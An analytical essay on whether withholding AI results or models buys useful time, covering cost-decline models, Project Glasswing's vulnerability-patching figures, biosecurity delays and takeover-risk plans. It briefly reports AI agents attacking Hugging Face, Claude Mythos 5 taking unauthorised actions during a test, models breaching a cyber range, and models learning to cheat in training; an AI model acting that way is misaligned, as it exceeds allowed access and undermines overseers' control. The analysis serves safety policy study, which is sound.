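A developer spends money on computing to train a model. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how good a model those operations produce. An investment *i* buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, which produce a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how often the model labels an image correctly. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the same investment gives a higher *p*.

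Pilz and colleagues draw two consequences from this. The first, which they call the access effect, is that the cost of any fixed level of performance falls, so more groups can afford it. The second, the performance effect, is that any fixed budget buys a better model than before. Suppose a large company, a medium-sized firm and an individual each keep their spending constant. The company is the first to train a model with some new capability, and the firm and then the individual can afford to train one later. By then the company, on the same budget, has reached capabilities that the other two still can't.

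The figures they collect give a rough estimate of how long catching up takes. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months. Recorded prices fell at roughly that rate. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost halved about every seven months.

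The table applies these rates to a rival that starts with the same algorithms as the leader but a smaller budget. In the middle column the rival gets every later algorithmic improvement immediately, and in the last column it gets none and has to wait for cheaper chips.

| Rival's budget compared with the leader's | Wait if algorithms keep improving for everyone | Wait if only hardware improves |
|---|---|---|
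| One half | 6.5 months | 24 months |
| One tenth | 22 months | 80 months |
| One hundredth | 43 months | 159 months |

The gap between the two columns is why withholding an algorithm might matter more than withholding one model. Real rivals fall somewhere between the columns because they do their own research. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Others now get such improvements mainly through leaks, job changes and rediscovery.

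The leading AI developers have increased their spending over time. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, more than twenty times as much as GPT-3, and growth on that scale widens their lead. The lead shrinks when further improvement has little practical value. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing more to gain and everyone else could catch up.

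The model treats computing as the main factor in what an AI system can do, but a group that can pay for the computing may still lack the engineers or the data. The leader may also not notice what its own system can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only once the system is widely available, and then nobody will have used the lag to prepare.

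A test that AISI published in December 2026 shows a leader gaining a new capability and the price of that capability falling soon afterwards. The test network, Zero Energy, was better defended than the earlier ones and had no planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. A typical run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These are the costs of running a model, whereas Pilz and colleagues write about the cost of training one. The network had no human defenders, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

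### GPT-3, AlphaFold 3 and o1

The lags between open and closed models are averages over many releases, most of which involved no decision to withhold anything for safety. Three older cases show what happened when a developer announced a particular result but withheld part of it. The motives were partly or mainly commercial in all three, but a rival faces the same obstacle whatever the motive.

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a May 2020 paper that gave the model's size, its design and the mixture of texts it was trained on. OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the model. In May 2022, Meta announced OPT-175B, a deliberate imitation of GPT-3 at the same size, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. In Meta's own tests, OPT-175B matched GPT-3 on most tasks and did worse on a few. In July 2022, an international group of volunteers published BLOOM, a similar model that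 anyone could download.

Ben Cottier studied the spread of GPT-3-like models in 2022 and found that the main obstacles were the cost of computing and the shortage of engineers who could manage such a large training run. Both obstacles apply to a group that has read the paper but lacks the weights, because it must train the model itself. If OpenAI had published the weights, a university group that could run GPT-3 but not train it would have had the model almost at once, so withholding the weights accounts for nearly all of that group's two-year wait.

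The same two years are a poor guide to how fast a rich laboratory could catch up. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a language model larger than GPT-3, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it until December 2021. Judging by announcements alone, DeepMind would have seemed 19 months behind. Meta could presumably have paid to train a copy of GPT-3 in 2020 as well, so part of its lag is time when it was not trying.

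AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that attach to them. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, its sister company in drug discovery, described it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. They explained the algorithm in detail but withheld the code and the weights. Scientists could use a free website that limited daily predictions and excluded most drug-like molecules. Many protested that they could not check the results, and Google DeepMind promised to release the code within six months.

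Chai Discovery, a start-up, released a comparable model called Chai-1 on 9 September, four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. The company reported a 77% success rate on a standard test of predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. The test covers only one of the several kinds of prediction AlphaFold 3 makes. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code on 11 November and offered the weights to academics on request.

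Chai caught up in months, whereas Meta had needed two years. The model of Pilz and colleagues suggests that this was partly because protein models need far less computing than general language models. Pilz and colleagues note that an earlier AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did. Most of the training data was also public, so a competent group with the published algorithm had nearly everything it needed. Withholding the code can have delayed scientists who were content with Chai-1 by about four months at most.

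OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers a question. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the raw reasoning from users, partly so that competitors could not learn from it. But it said that it had trained o1 to reason this way by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for good results. It also showed that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what it was.

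DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview, it released R1, with the weights and a paper on the method. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the full version of o1, and 71.5% on difficult science questions, against 75.7%. On Epoch's broader index, even the May 2025 version of R1 scores slightly below o1, at 142.2 against 142.8, a difference well within the margin of error.

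It is hard to say how much time the secrecy bought. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's head of research, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which would mean R1 was not a fully independent rediscovery. Secrecy bought a little over two months if DeepSeek would have needed two months to apply a method published in September, and less if DeepSeek was already close to that method.

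The match on tests may also have meant little in practice. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the paid work that closed models do. "No one" is surely an exaggeration, but R1's test scores do not settle what people could do with it, which a defender worried about misuse would also want to know.

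DeepSeek also had not caught up with OpenAI itself when it released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI had announced o3, a stronger reasoning model, a month earlier, though it did not release o3 until April 2025.

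## Whether defences get built in time

Open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to match the hacking ability of closed ones. A delay of that length is worth having only if people can use the time to reduce the harm (premise 2) and do so soon enough (premise 3). Both premises are easiest to test for defences against misuse, since people can at least count the software flaws they have fixed.

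### From warning to protection

Defenders have to learn of a threat, design a countermeasure, test it, distribute it and install it. When someone reports a flaw in a program, its maintainers write a corrected version, called a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and publish it. Everyone who runs the program then has to install the patch. A vaccine goes through the same steps, but testing requires clinical trials, and distribution requires factories and refrigerated lorries.

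The slowest step largely determines how much delay is useful. Suppose maintainers need two weeks to write and test a patch, and users take three months to install it. A one-month delay gets the patch published but leaves most users exposed. A delay of three and a half months covers the whole process, and anything longer adds no protection against that flaw. A tool that wrote and tested patches instantly would shorten the process by only two weeks.

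When there are thousands of flaws, the number that maintainers can fix each week matters too. If a model finds 1,000 a week and maintainers can fix 50, the queue grows by 950 a week. Finding flaws twice as fast would then help only by letting maintainers choose more serious ones to fix first.

Nobody can prepare for a capability that a developer keeps completely secret, so some developers have tried defender-first release, giving a model or finding to people who can build defences before giving it to everyone else.

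### Project Glasswing

The best-documented case of defender-first release in AI began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic believed that this general-purpose model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that received access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use, and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

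Anthropic withheld a model. It kept the weights to itself and gave access only to the chosen group, but it published the model's test results and technical accounts of some flaws that maintainers had already patched, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said at the time that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

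According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models similar to Mythos within six to twelve months.

In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the world's web traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic gave no total for how many of these flaws the partners had fixed.

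Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the model may not account for the whole increase. Still, the 271 fixes came within weeks. Mozilla employs the people who write the browser, and it can test and publish a new version without waiting for anyone else. Most copies of Firefox then update themselves.

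### Open-source flaws found and fixed

Open-source software has the most complete public record because Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find there. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the number of flaws Anthropic had reported and the number maintainers had patched by 22 May. Anthropic's update of the same day gives the number of suspected flaws, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

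| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patches that users had installed | unknown | unknown |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had risen from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week on average, and maintainers patched about 23. At 23 a week, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws already waiting.

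That is probably too pessimistic, because some of the 4,500 are not real flaws. Anthropic paid outside security firms to check 6,376 of the suspected flaws, and they confirmed 94.2%. But it sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without this check. Anthropic also believes it misses some patches, since maintainers do not always announce them.

Checking suspected flaws takes so long that in October Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). It had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 of them by hand. Anthropic then launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan of their own code and check the results themselves.

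This moves the work to people who were already short of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, his project rejected 19 and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, with nine still to assess. One project is a small sample, but it confirmed a far smaller share of reports than the security firms, which confirmed 94.2%. Part of the difference comes from how the firms' figure is defined. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so a report can count as correct and still be useless to the maintainer who has to read it.

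Some maintainers had asked Anthropic as early as May to send reports more slowly, because they needed time to write patches. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but the project was then only weeks old, so flaws that would take months to patch could hardly have affected that average. By then maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

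Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and proposes repairs, used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies being able to change their own code at once, whereas an open-source fix usually waits for a volunteer. Claude Security ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, so its customers' progress can't count as a benefit of access to Mythos Preview.

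### The critics' count

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). His figure comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which reveals a flaw's details only after the period for private repair has ended. The 629 comes from Anthropic's overall count, which includes every patch the company knows of. The ledger's delay probably explains most of the gap. For the number of flaws fixed, 629 is the better figure, though it is harder for outsiders to check.

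Garrity also suggests, based on about 1,670 duplicates in the ledger, that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic uses "duplicate" to mean that two of its own findings describe the same flaw. Flaws that other people found independently would be counted among the 419 findings Anthropic has withdrawn, which also include errors, so the ledger doesn't show how often this happens.

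His strongest point is that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he has traced to Anthropic. He concludes that the flaws are of little use to attackers. He may be right, but a successful defence would produce the same result, since attackers would also leave a flaw unused if it was patched before they learned of it. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to compare these flaws with similar ones that nobody patched early.

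Another criticism is that defenders did not need Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which other models, some small and open-weight, reproduced much of the analysis Anthropic had shown. In one study, the security company AISLE gave the models the relevant code, which made the task easier than searching a whole operating system for a flaw. The studies weaken the claim that only Mythos Preview could recognise such flaws, but provide little evidence that other models could have found them unaided.

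### Installing the patch

A published patch protects only the people who install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026) reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to deal with flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days for other flaws. Moody's, the credit-rating company, based these figures on data from February 2026, so organisations may have become faster since.

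Attackers usually move sooner. The security company Rapid7 studied 43 serious flaws that attackers began using between July and September 2026. On average, they started three days after the flaw became public, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). The average excludes the many flaws that attackers ignore, but it means that a typical organisation is months too late for the flaws that matter most.

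Publishing a patch can increase the danger for a while, since attackers can learn from it that a flaw exists and roughly where to look. On 29 July, Broadcom patched a flaw in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers. SC Media's *Patched VMware vCenter bug targeted in ransomware campaigns* reports that attackers were using the flaw by 3 August and that ransomware gangs had joined them by mid-September. A security consultant quoted there infers from the speed that AI helped the attackers, but people have exploited newly patched flaws this quickly without AI.

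Even browsers that update themselves leave a gap between the repair of a flaw and its delivery to users. Chrome, Edge and several other browsers are built on the open-source project Chromium, whose developers make repairs in public code before the finished browsers reach users. TechRadar's *Multiple hacking groups found using the same Chrome malware* (2026) describes four groups that used two Chromium flaws during this gap, all within about a week. Users could not have shortened the gap by installing updates sooner, because the delay was in distribution.

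Public bodies are particularly slow to fix flaws. Detectify, a company that scans its customers' systems for flaws, found that public bodies fixed 8.3% of serious flaws within 90 days of detection, compared with 37.4% for technology companies. In Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026), Detectify's chief executive blames old systems, slow purchasing rules, too few specialists and services that can't easily go offline. A model that is better at finding flaws does not remove any of these obstacles.

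By Lambert's estimate, defenders of open-source software had about five months before an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview. Two weeks to write a patch plus Moody's median of 107 days comes to four months. A flaw therefore had to reach its maintainers by early May for an affected organisation to have an even chance of being protected in time. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported less than a third of the flaws it would report by November. This is a rough calculation, but if Lambert is right, the delay from restricting Mythos Preview was too short for most of those flaws.

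A longer delay would have helped only gradually. At 23 patches a week, another month would have produced about 100 more, and some users would have installed existing patches. More maintainers might have helped more than extra time. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar view. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) extended access to about 150 more organisations, but also set out plans to shift the company's support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting patches installed.

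The worst outcome had not arrived by the autumn. AI played an operational part in only 8% of the attacks and other threats in the reports Rapid7 tracked, and people still chose the targets. In late October, a run of critical flaw announcements strained incident responders, and some called it "Black October". Lambert thinks the strain is partly a good sign, because it means more people are repairing things, though he expects the rise in reported flaws to continue for a long time. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that experts expect attackers to benefit from AI for two to three years before defenders do. If they are right, the roughly five months after April were only a small part of the dangerous period.

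### Other restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic itself ended part of the restriction. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* reports that the company said in late May it would release a model of this class "in the coming weeks". In June, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. It kept Claude Mythos 5 for selected users.

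People still disagree about whether any open-weight model, which an attacker could run without such safeguards, has matched Mythos Preview. In July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that an open-weight model had beaten several closed ones at finding one kind of flaw, but that none came close to Mythos at producing working attacks. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3, released later, has caught up, but UK AISI has not shown that the two models perform equally well on the same tests.

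Anthropic has since tried ways of helping defenders without giving them the model. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and send them the findings, but could not question the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This is harder to misuse than open access because customers can't give the model other tasks. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a programme with three levels of access, which other security professionals can apply to join.

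OpenAI restricted less of its product than Anthropic did. It released GPT-5.6 to the public in the summer but reserved the model's strongest security functions for members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Individual security workers can apply as well as organisations, so the programme can reach a maintainer whom nobody would have thought to invite to Glasswing. But OpenAI has to check many more people, and the public model's safeguards have to work from the first day, whereas Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from the public while it developed safeguards.

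When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access to it at first, selected defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for almost six months. The restriction could add little to their head start on the kinds of flaw that Mythos Preview could already find. It could matter more for anything the older models could not do, if the people with early access use the time to look for it.

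### Gaps in DNA screening

In one case from biology, defenders got through most of the steps before the public heard of the problem. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and dangerous organisms. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began investigating whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat these checks. Working only on computers, they and their colleagues designed tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins, and the screening software missed many of them.

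The team told only the makers of the software and a few government and industry bodies about the finding while the makers worked on an update. *Science* published the results in October 2025. After the update, the software caught on average about 97% of the altered versions that the researchers thought most likely to work. The team did not publish the sensitive data. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science holds it and decides which researchers may see it.

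In this case, people withheld a research finding and its data, but the design tools were already public. Anyone who thought of the same test could have run it, so nobody knows how much time the secrecy gained. The time was still useful because the repair was an update to existing software maintained by a small number of companies, so nobody had to persuade millions of users to install anything.

The update left about 3% of the most worrying versions undetected. That figure depends on a computer's prediction of which proteins would work, since nobody made them. The update also did nothing about companies that don't screen their orders, and the software may not recognise what future design tools produce. The researchers compared their work to computer security, where defenders expect to keep issuing patches.

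### Waiting for a treatment

In 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They published the discovery but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because they knew of no effective treatment, and planned to release it once one was available. Later tests confirmed that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin, and the sequence became public.

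In this case, the only remaining step was to test an existing antitoxin that manufacturers already knew how to produce. If the tests had failed, someone would have had to develop a new antitoxin, show that it was safe and manufacture enough of it, which could have taken years. When the sequence was withheld in 2013, nobody could have known how long it would need to stay secret. Tying release to a confirmed treatment dealt with that uncertainty better than a fixed date would have, but without a final date the sequence might have stayed secret indefinitely.

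### Defences that take years

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues for a much longer delay. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, he worries about research that identifies which viruses could cause a pandemic. He argues that once such a finding is public, the number of people able to misuse it grows as biotechnology gets cheaper and easier, and could reach tens of thousands within a decade. A pandemic can also spread faster than anyone can make and distribute a vaccine.

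Esvelt therefore wants defences that work against any virus. His paper proposes monitoring that would detect an unfamiliar virus early, protective equipment good enough to keep essential workers at their jobs, and lighting that kills germs in indoor air. Engineers still have to develop some of this and test whether it is safe. Governments then have to pay for it, factories have to produce it in huge quantities, and builders have to fit the lights. Few of these steps are like updating software, and an early warning alone speeds up only the development and testing.

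Esvelt argues for secrecy only when a threat would move faster than the defence. In 2014 he helped to publish the idea of using gene editing to spread a genetic change through a wild population, before anyone had built such a system with the new tools. He thought it safe to discuss openly because the change would spread slowly and scientists could detect and counter it.

A simple calculation shows why a few months do so much less here. Suppose that once a dangerous result is public, the chance of an attack is 20% a year until the defence is ready, and that nobody else finds the result in the meantime. If the defence takes six months, publishing immediately carries a 10.6% chance of an attack before it is ready, and withholding the result for six months removes that chance. If the defence takes ten years, the chance is 89.3% with immediate publication, and withholding for six months only lowers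 it to 88.0%. Lowering it to 20% would require withholding the result for nine years.

One laboratory can rarely keep a result from others for nine years, because someone else is likely to find it sooner. Esvelt therefore proposes a treaty under which countries would stop looking for viruses that could cause pandemics. This is closer to Szilard and Weisskopf's plan for fission than to Project Glasswing, and it faces the same difficulty of getting everyone to agree. Even if every country kept to the treaty, it could still fail on premise 3, because the extra years would protect nobody unless governments bought the equipment and installed the lights.

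## Using the time for safety research

Toner leaves loss of control out of her case for adaptation, but a delay could still reduce that danger if researchers used it to make AI systems safer. Much safety research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Researchers also work on ways to monitor AI systems, limit what they can access and protect their weights.

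Progress in safety research is harder to measure than progress in patching software. Nobody can test an alignment method on a system that doesn't exist yet, and a method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

### Spending a lead

A company that is six months ahead of its nearest competitor can stop improving its models for two months, put everyone on safety research and still be four months ahead. A company that is only a week ahead would lose its lead almost at once if it did the same.

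In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. In a close race, a company might be unable to win if it used any safety method that delayed its system or limited the system's performance. Publishing research reduces the front-runner's lead, so withholding it can preserve time for safety work.

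Bostrom expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, and thought that openness about safety methods and a developer's goals was probably good in the long term too. By his argument, a company might withhold a cheaper way of training models but publish a way of detecting when a model lies. The choice is harder for some methods. For example, safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, in which a model learns to give the kind of answers people prefer, but the technique also helped make ChatGPT a successful product.

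The two delays Bostrom mentions reduce a lead differently. A two-month pause shortens it by two months once, but a safety measure that slows all later research shortens it further every month. If the measure slows the leader by 10%, a rival that works at the leader's original speed and starts one month behind catches up in ten months.

If the leading company pauses, it delays the first model with a given dangerous capability only until the next company builds one. If the leader is three months ahead, a six-week pause delays that model by six weeks, but a six-month pause delays it by only three months, and the model's safety then depends on how careful the second company is.

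### Which research a delay helps

Some research has to happen in sequence because each round depends on the last. For example, researchers may train a model, find that it has learned to cheat, change the training and try again. Other work is easy to divide, such as searching a company's software for flaws or trying thousands of ways to make a model misbehave. Adding people speeds up divisible work but does little to shorten a series of steps that each take a month.

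Suppose a project has six months of sequential steps, plus 120 researcher-months of work that any number of people can share. With *n* researchers, it takes 6 + 120/*n* months. A team of 20 needs a year, and hiring 20 more people saves three months, which helps as much as a three-month delay. A team of 120 needs seven months, and doubling it saves only two weeks. A company with few safety researchers may therefore gain more by moving people into safety research than by waiting, while a company that has already moved them mostly needs time. Real projects are less tidy because new people need training and one good idea can make several steps unnecessary.

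Some research also needs a capable model to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. The models of that time, he says, could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well and what happens when developers don't.

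He probably undervalues the earlier work. In December 2022 his company, Anthropic, published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and later used it to train Claude. Researchers could learn something useful from weaker models, though they could hardly have used them to study a swarm of agents attacking a website.

A capable model can also do some of the research. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR's researchers believe that AI assistance explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If AI can speed up capability research, it may also speed up safety research, which a company can continue while it pauses capability work.

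*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* uses this possibility to argue for slowing down late. It summarises a plan for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead. By default the company keeps going until its models are capable enough, with some further work, to automate both AI research and safety research. It then stops making them more capable and spends most of its lead on safety. If such models let safety researchers do three times as much in a month, one month of delay after the models exist is worth three months of delay before, even without counting what researchers learn by studying the models.

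The plan has exceptions. A company that can't control its models up to that level may have to stop sooner. A company with an unusually long lead can pause before that level and again once it gets there. Poor security can also be a reason to slow down early. If a foreign rival advances mainly by stealing the leader's models and algorithms, the rival slows down whenever the leader does, so the leader loses very little by waiting.

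Waiting for better models also stops helping at some point, because people have to check the research that AI systems produce. Once checking takes up all their time, a more capable model doesn't increase the number of results they can trust.

Some safety work is only useful if a company finishes it before training the model. Better security can't recover weights that a thief has already copied, and a developer has to clean the training data before the model learns from it. A delay before training is therefore most useful for improving security and preparing the training itself, and a delay afterward for studying what the model does.

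### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, has estimated how likely an AI takeover would be under plans that allow different amounts of time. By a takeover he means that AI systems with goals their developers did not intend end up in control. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, each needing less political support than the one before.

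Under Plan A, strong international cooperation gives researchers about ten years, and he puts the risk of takeover at 7%. Plan B relies on the US government to secure one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on safety. Under Plan D, the company as a whole does not support this work, which is left to a small team inside it with limited computing power. Plan E has even less support, and he puts the risk of takeover at 75%.

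He reasons that time and political support determine how much safety work people can do before they have to rely on AI systems to manage the rest. Ten years allow heavy investment and a slow, controlled advance. If the company has only a few months, it has to hand the work over to AI quickly, and he expects the result might be "janky".

These figures are one researcher's judgement, and they don't isolate the value of time, because a world that agreed on Plan A would also put far more money and people into safety. A company that gained ten years but assigned nobody to the problem might be closer to Plan E. Dividing the 68-percentage-point difference between the two plans by ten years therefore wouldn't give the value of a month.

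However well a company uses a lead of months, a great deal of risk also remains. The plan in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* is meant to make good use of a short lead when nothing better is available, but the paper describes a takeover as arguably the most likely outcome.

### Anthropic's delays up to September 2026

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it right away. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that it had decided to use Claude for safety research first. It also said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and tried to be careful about demonstrating what the newest models could do. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

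In this case Anthropic withheld access to a finished model, Claude. If releasing it would have started the commercial race that ChatGPT started in November 2022, withholding it delayed the race by perhaps half a year. Researchers used the time, and Constitutional AI dates from those months. But Anthropic could have done the same research with Claude on sale, so the delay was only partly responsible for it.

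Anthropic has since made delay depend on its lead over competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it intends to take as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The February 2026 version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead.

This fits Bostrom's argument, because a company barely ahead can delay a dangerous model only briefly by stopping alone. But if several companies are close together and all follow the same policy, none of them stops. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review, objects that Anthropic has promised only to make a good argument for its decisions and will itself judge whether the argument is good. The review concludes that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain.

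Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by AISI. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. It was working on better monitoring, alignment and containment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for urgency: its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach a critical level of hacking ability.

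In his September essay, Amodei asked for much more time. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and he thought the Hugging Face attack showed what badly aligned agents might do once they became more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment.

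By Amodei's estimate of the gaps between companies, no American developer leads the others by that much time. The time he wants is in the range of Greenblatt's Plan B, which requires government involvement. He therefore called for companies and democratic governments to coordinate, so that developers could slow down without losing ground to one another.

He proposed slower development, which is different from publication restraint. A company could publish everything it discovers while training new models less often, or publish nothing and develop new models quickly.

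### The two delays of November 2026

Amodei's next essay, published on 30 November, describes a pause in releasing models and a postponement of training. Several news reports treated the two as the same thing.

The first concerns finished models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. Anthropic did this after finding that its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous uses, were below the standard it wanted for more capable models. The pause is a form of publication restraint and is to last until the classifiers improve.

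In the second case, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns its basic abilities from a very large body of data. Because Anthropic has no finished model to withhold, this is a training delay rather than publication restraint.

Johnson reports that Anthropic is pausing the release of its latest model and that this gives researchers six more weeks, but six weeks is the length of the training delay. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions only the release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* has a similar headline, but its text reports the release pause and the training delay as separate decisions.

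A release pause keeps a model from both criminals and honest customers, but the company can still use the model to develop the next one, so its lead may even grow. A training delay takes nothing away from anyone outside the company, but it uses up part of the company's lead. A six-week delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead if its nearest rival is three months behind, and about a ninth if the rival is twelve months behind.

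A training delay also doesn't slow a rival's own research, so it delays only rivals who depend on stealing Anthropic's next model or training their own models on its answers.

Anthropic took two smaller steps that affect its own use of models. It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It will also try waiting two weeks before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. These steps address Amodei's worry about AI speeding up its own development, which a release pause does not. Two weeks is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

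The value of using a lead for safety research also depends on how the company got the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that being ahead accelerates the whole field. He thinks the leader can make up for this through a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that other companies also copy the racing, and that Amodei admits a company can set an example without being first. A six-week delay doesn't make up for Anthropic's efforts to get ahead if those efforts brought dangerous models forward by more than six weeks.

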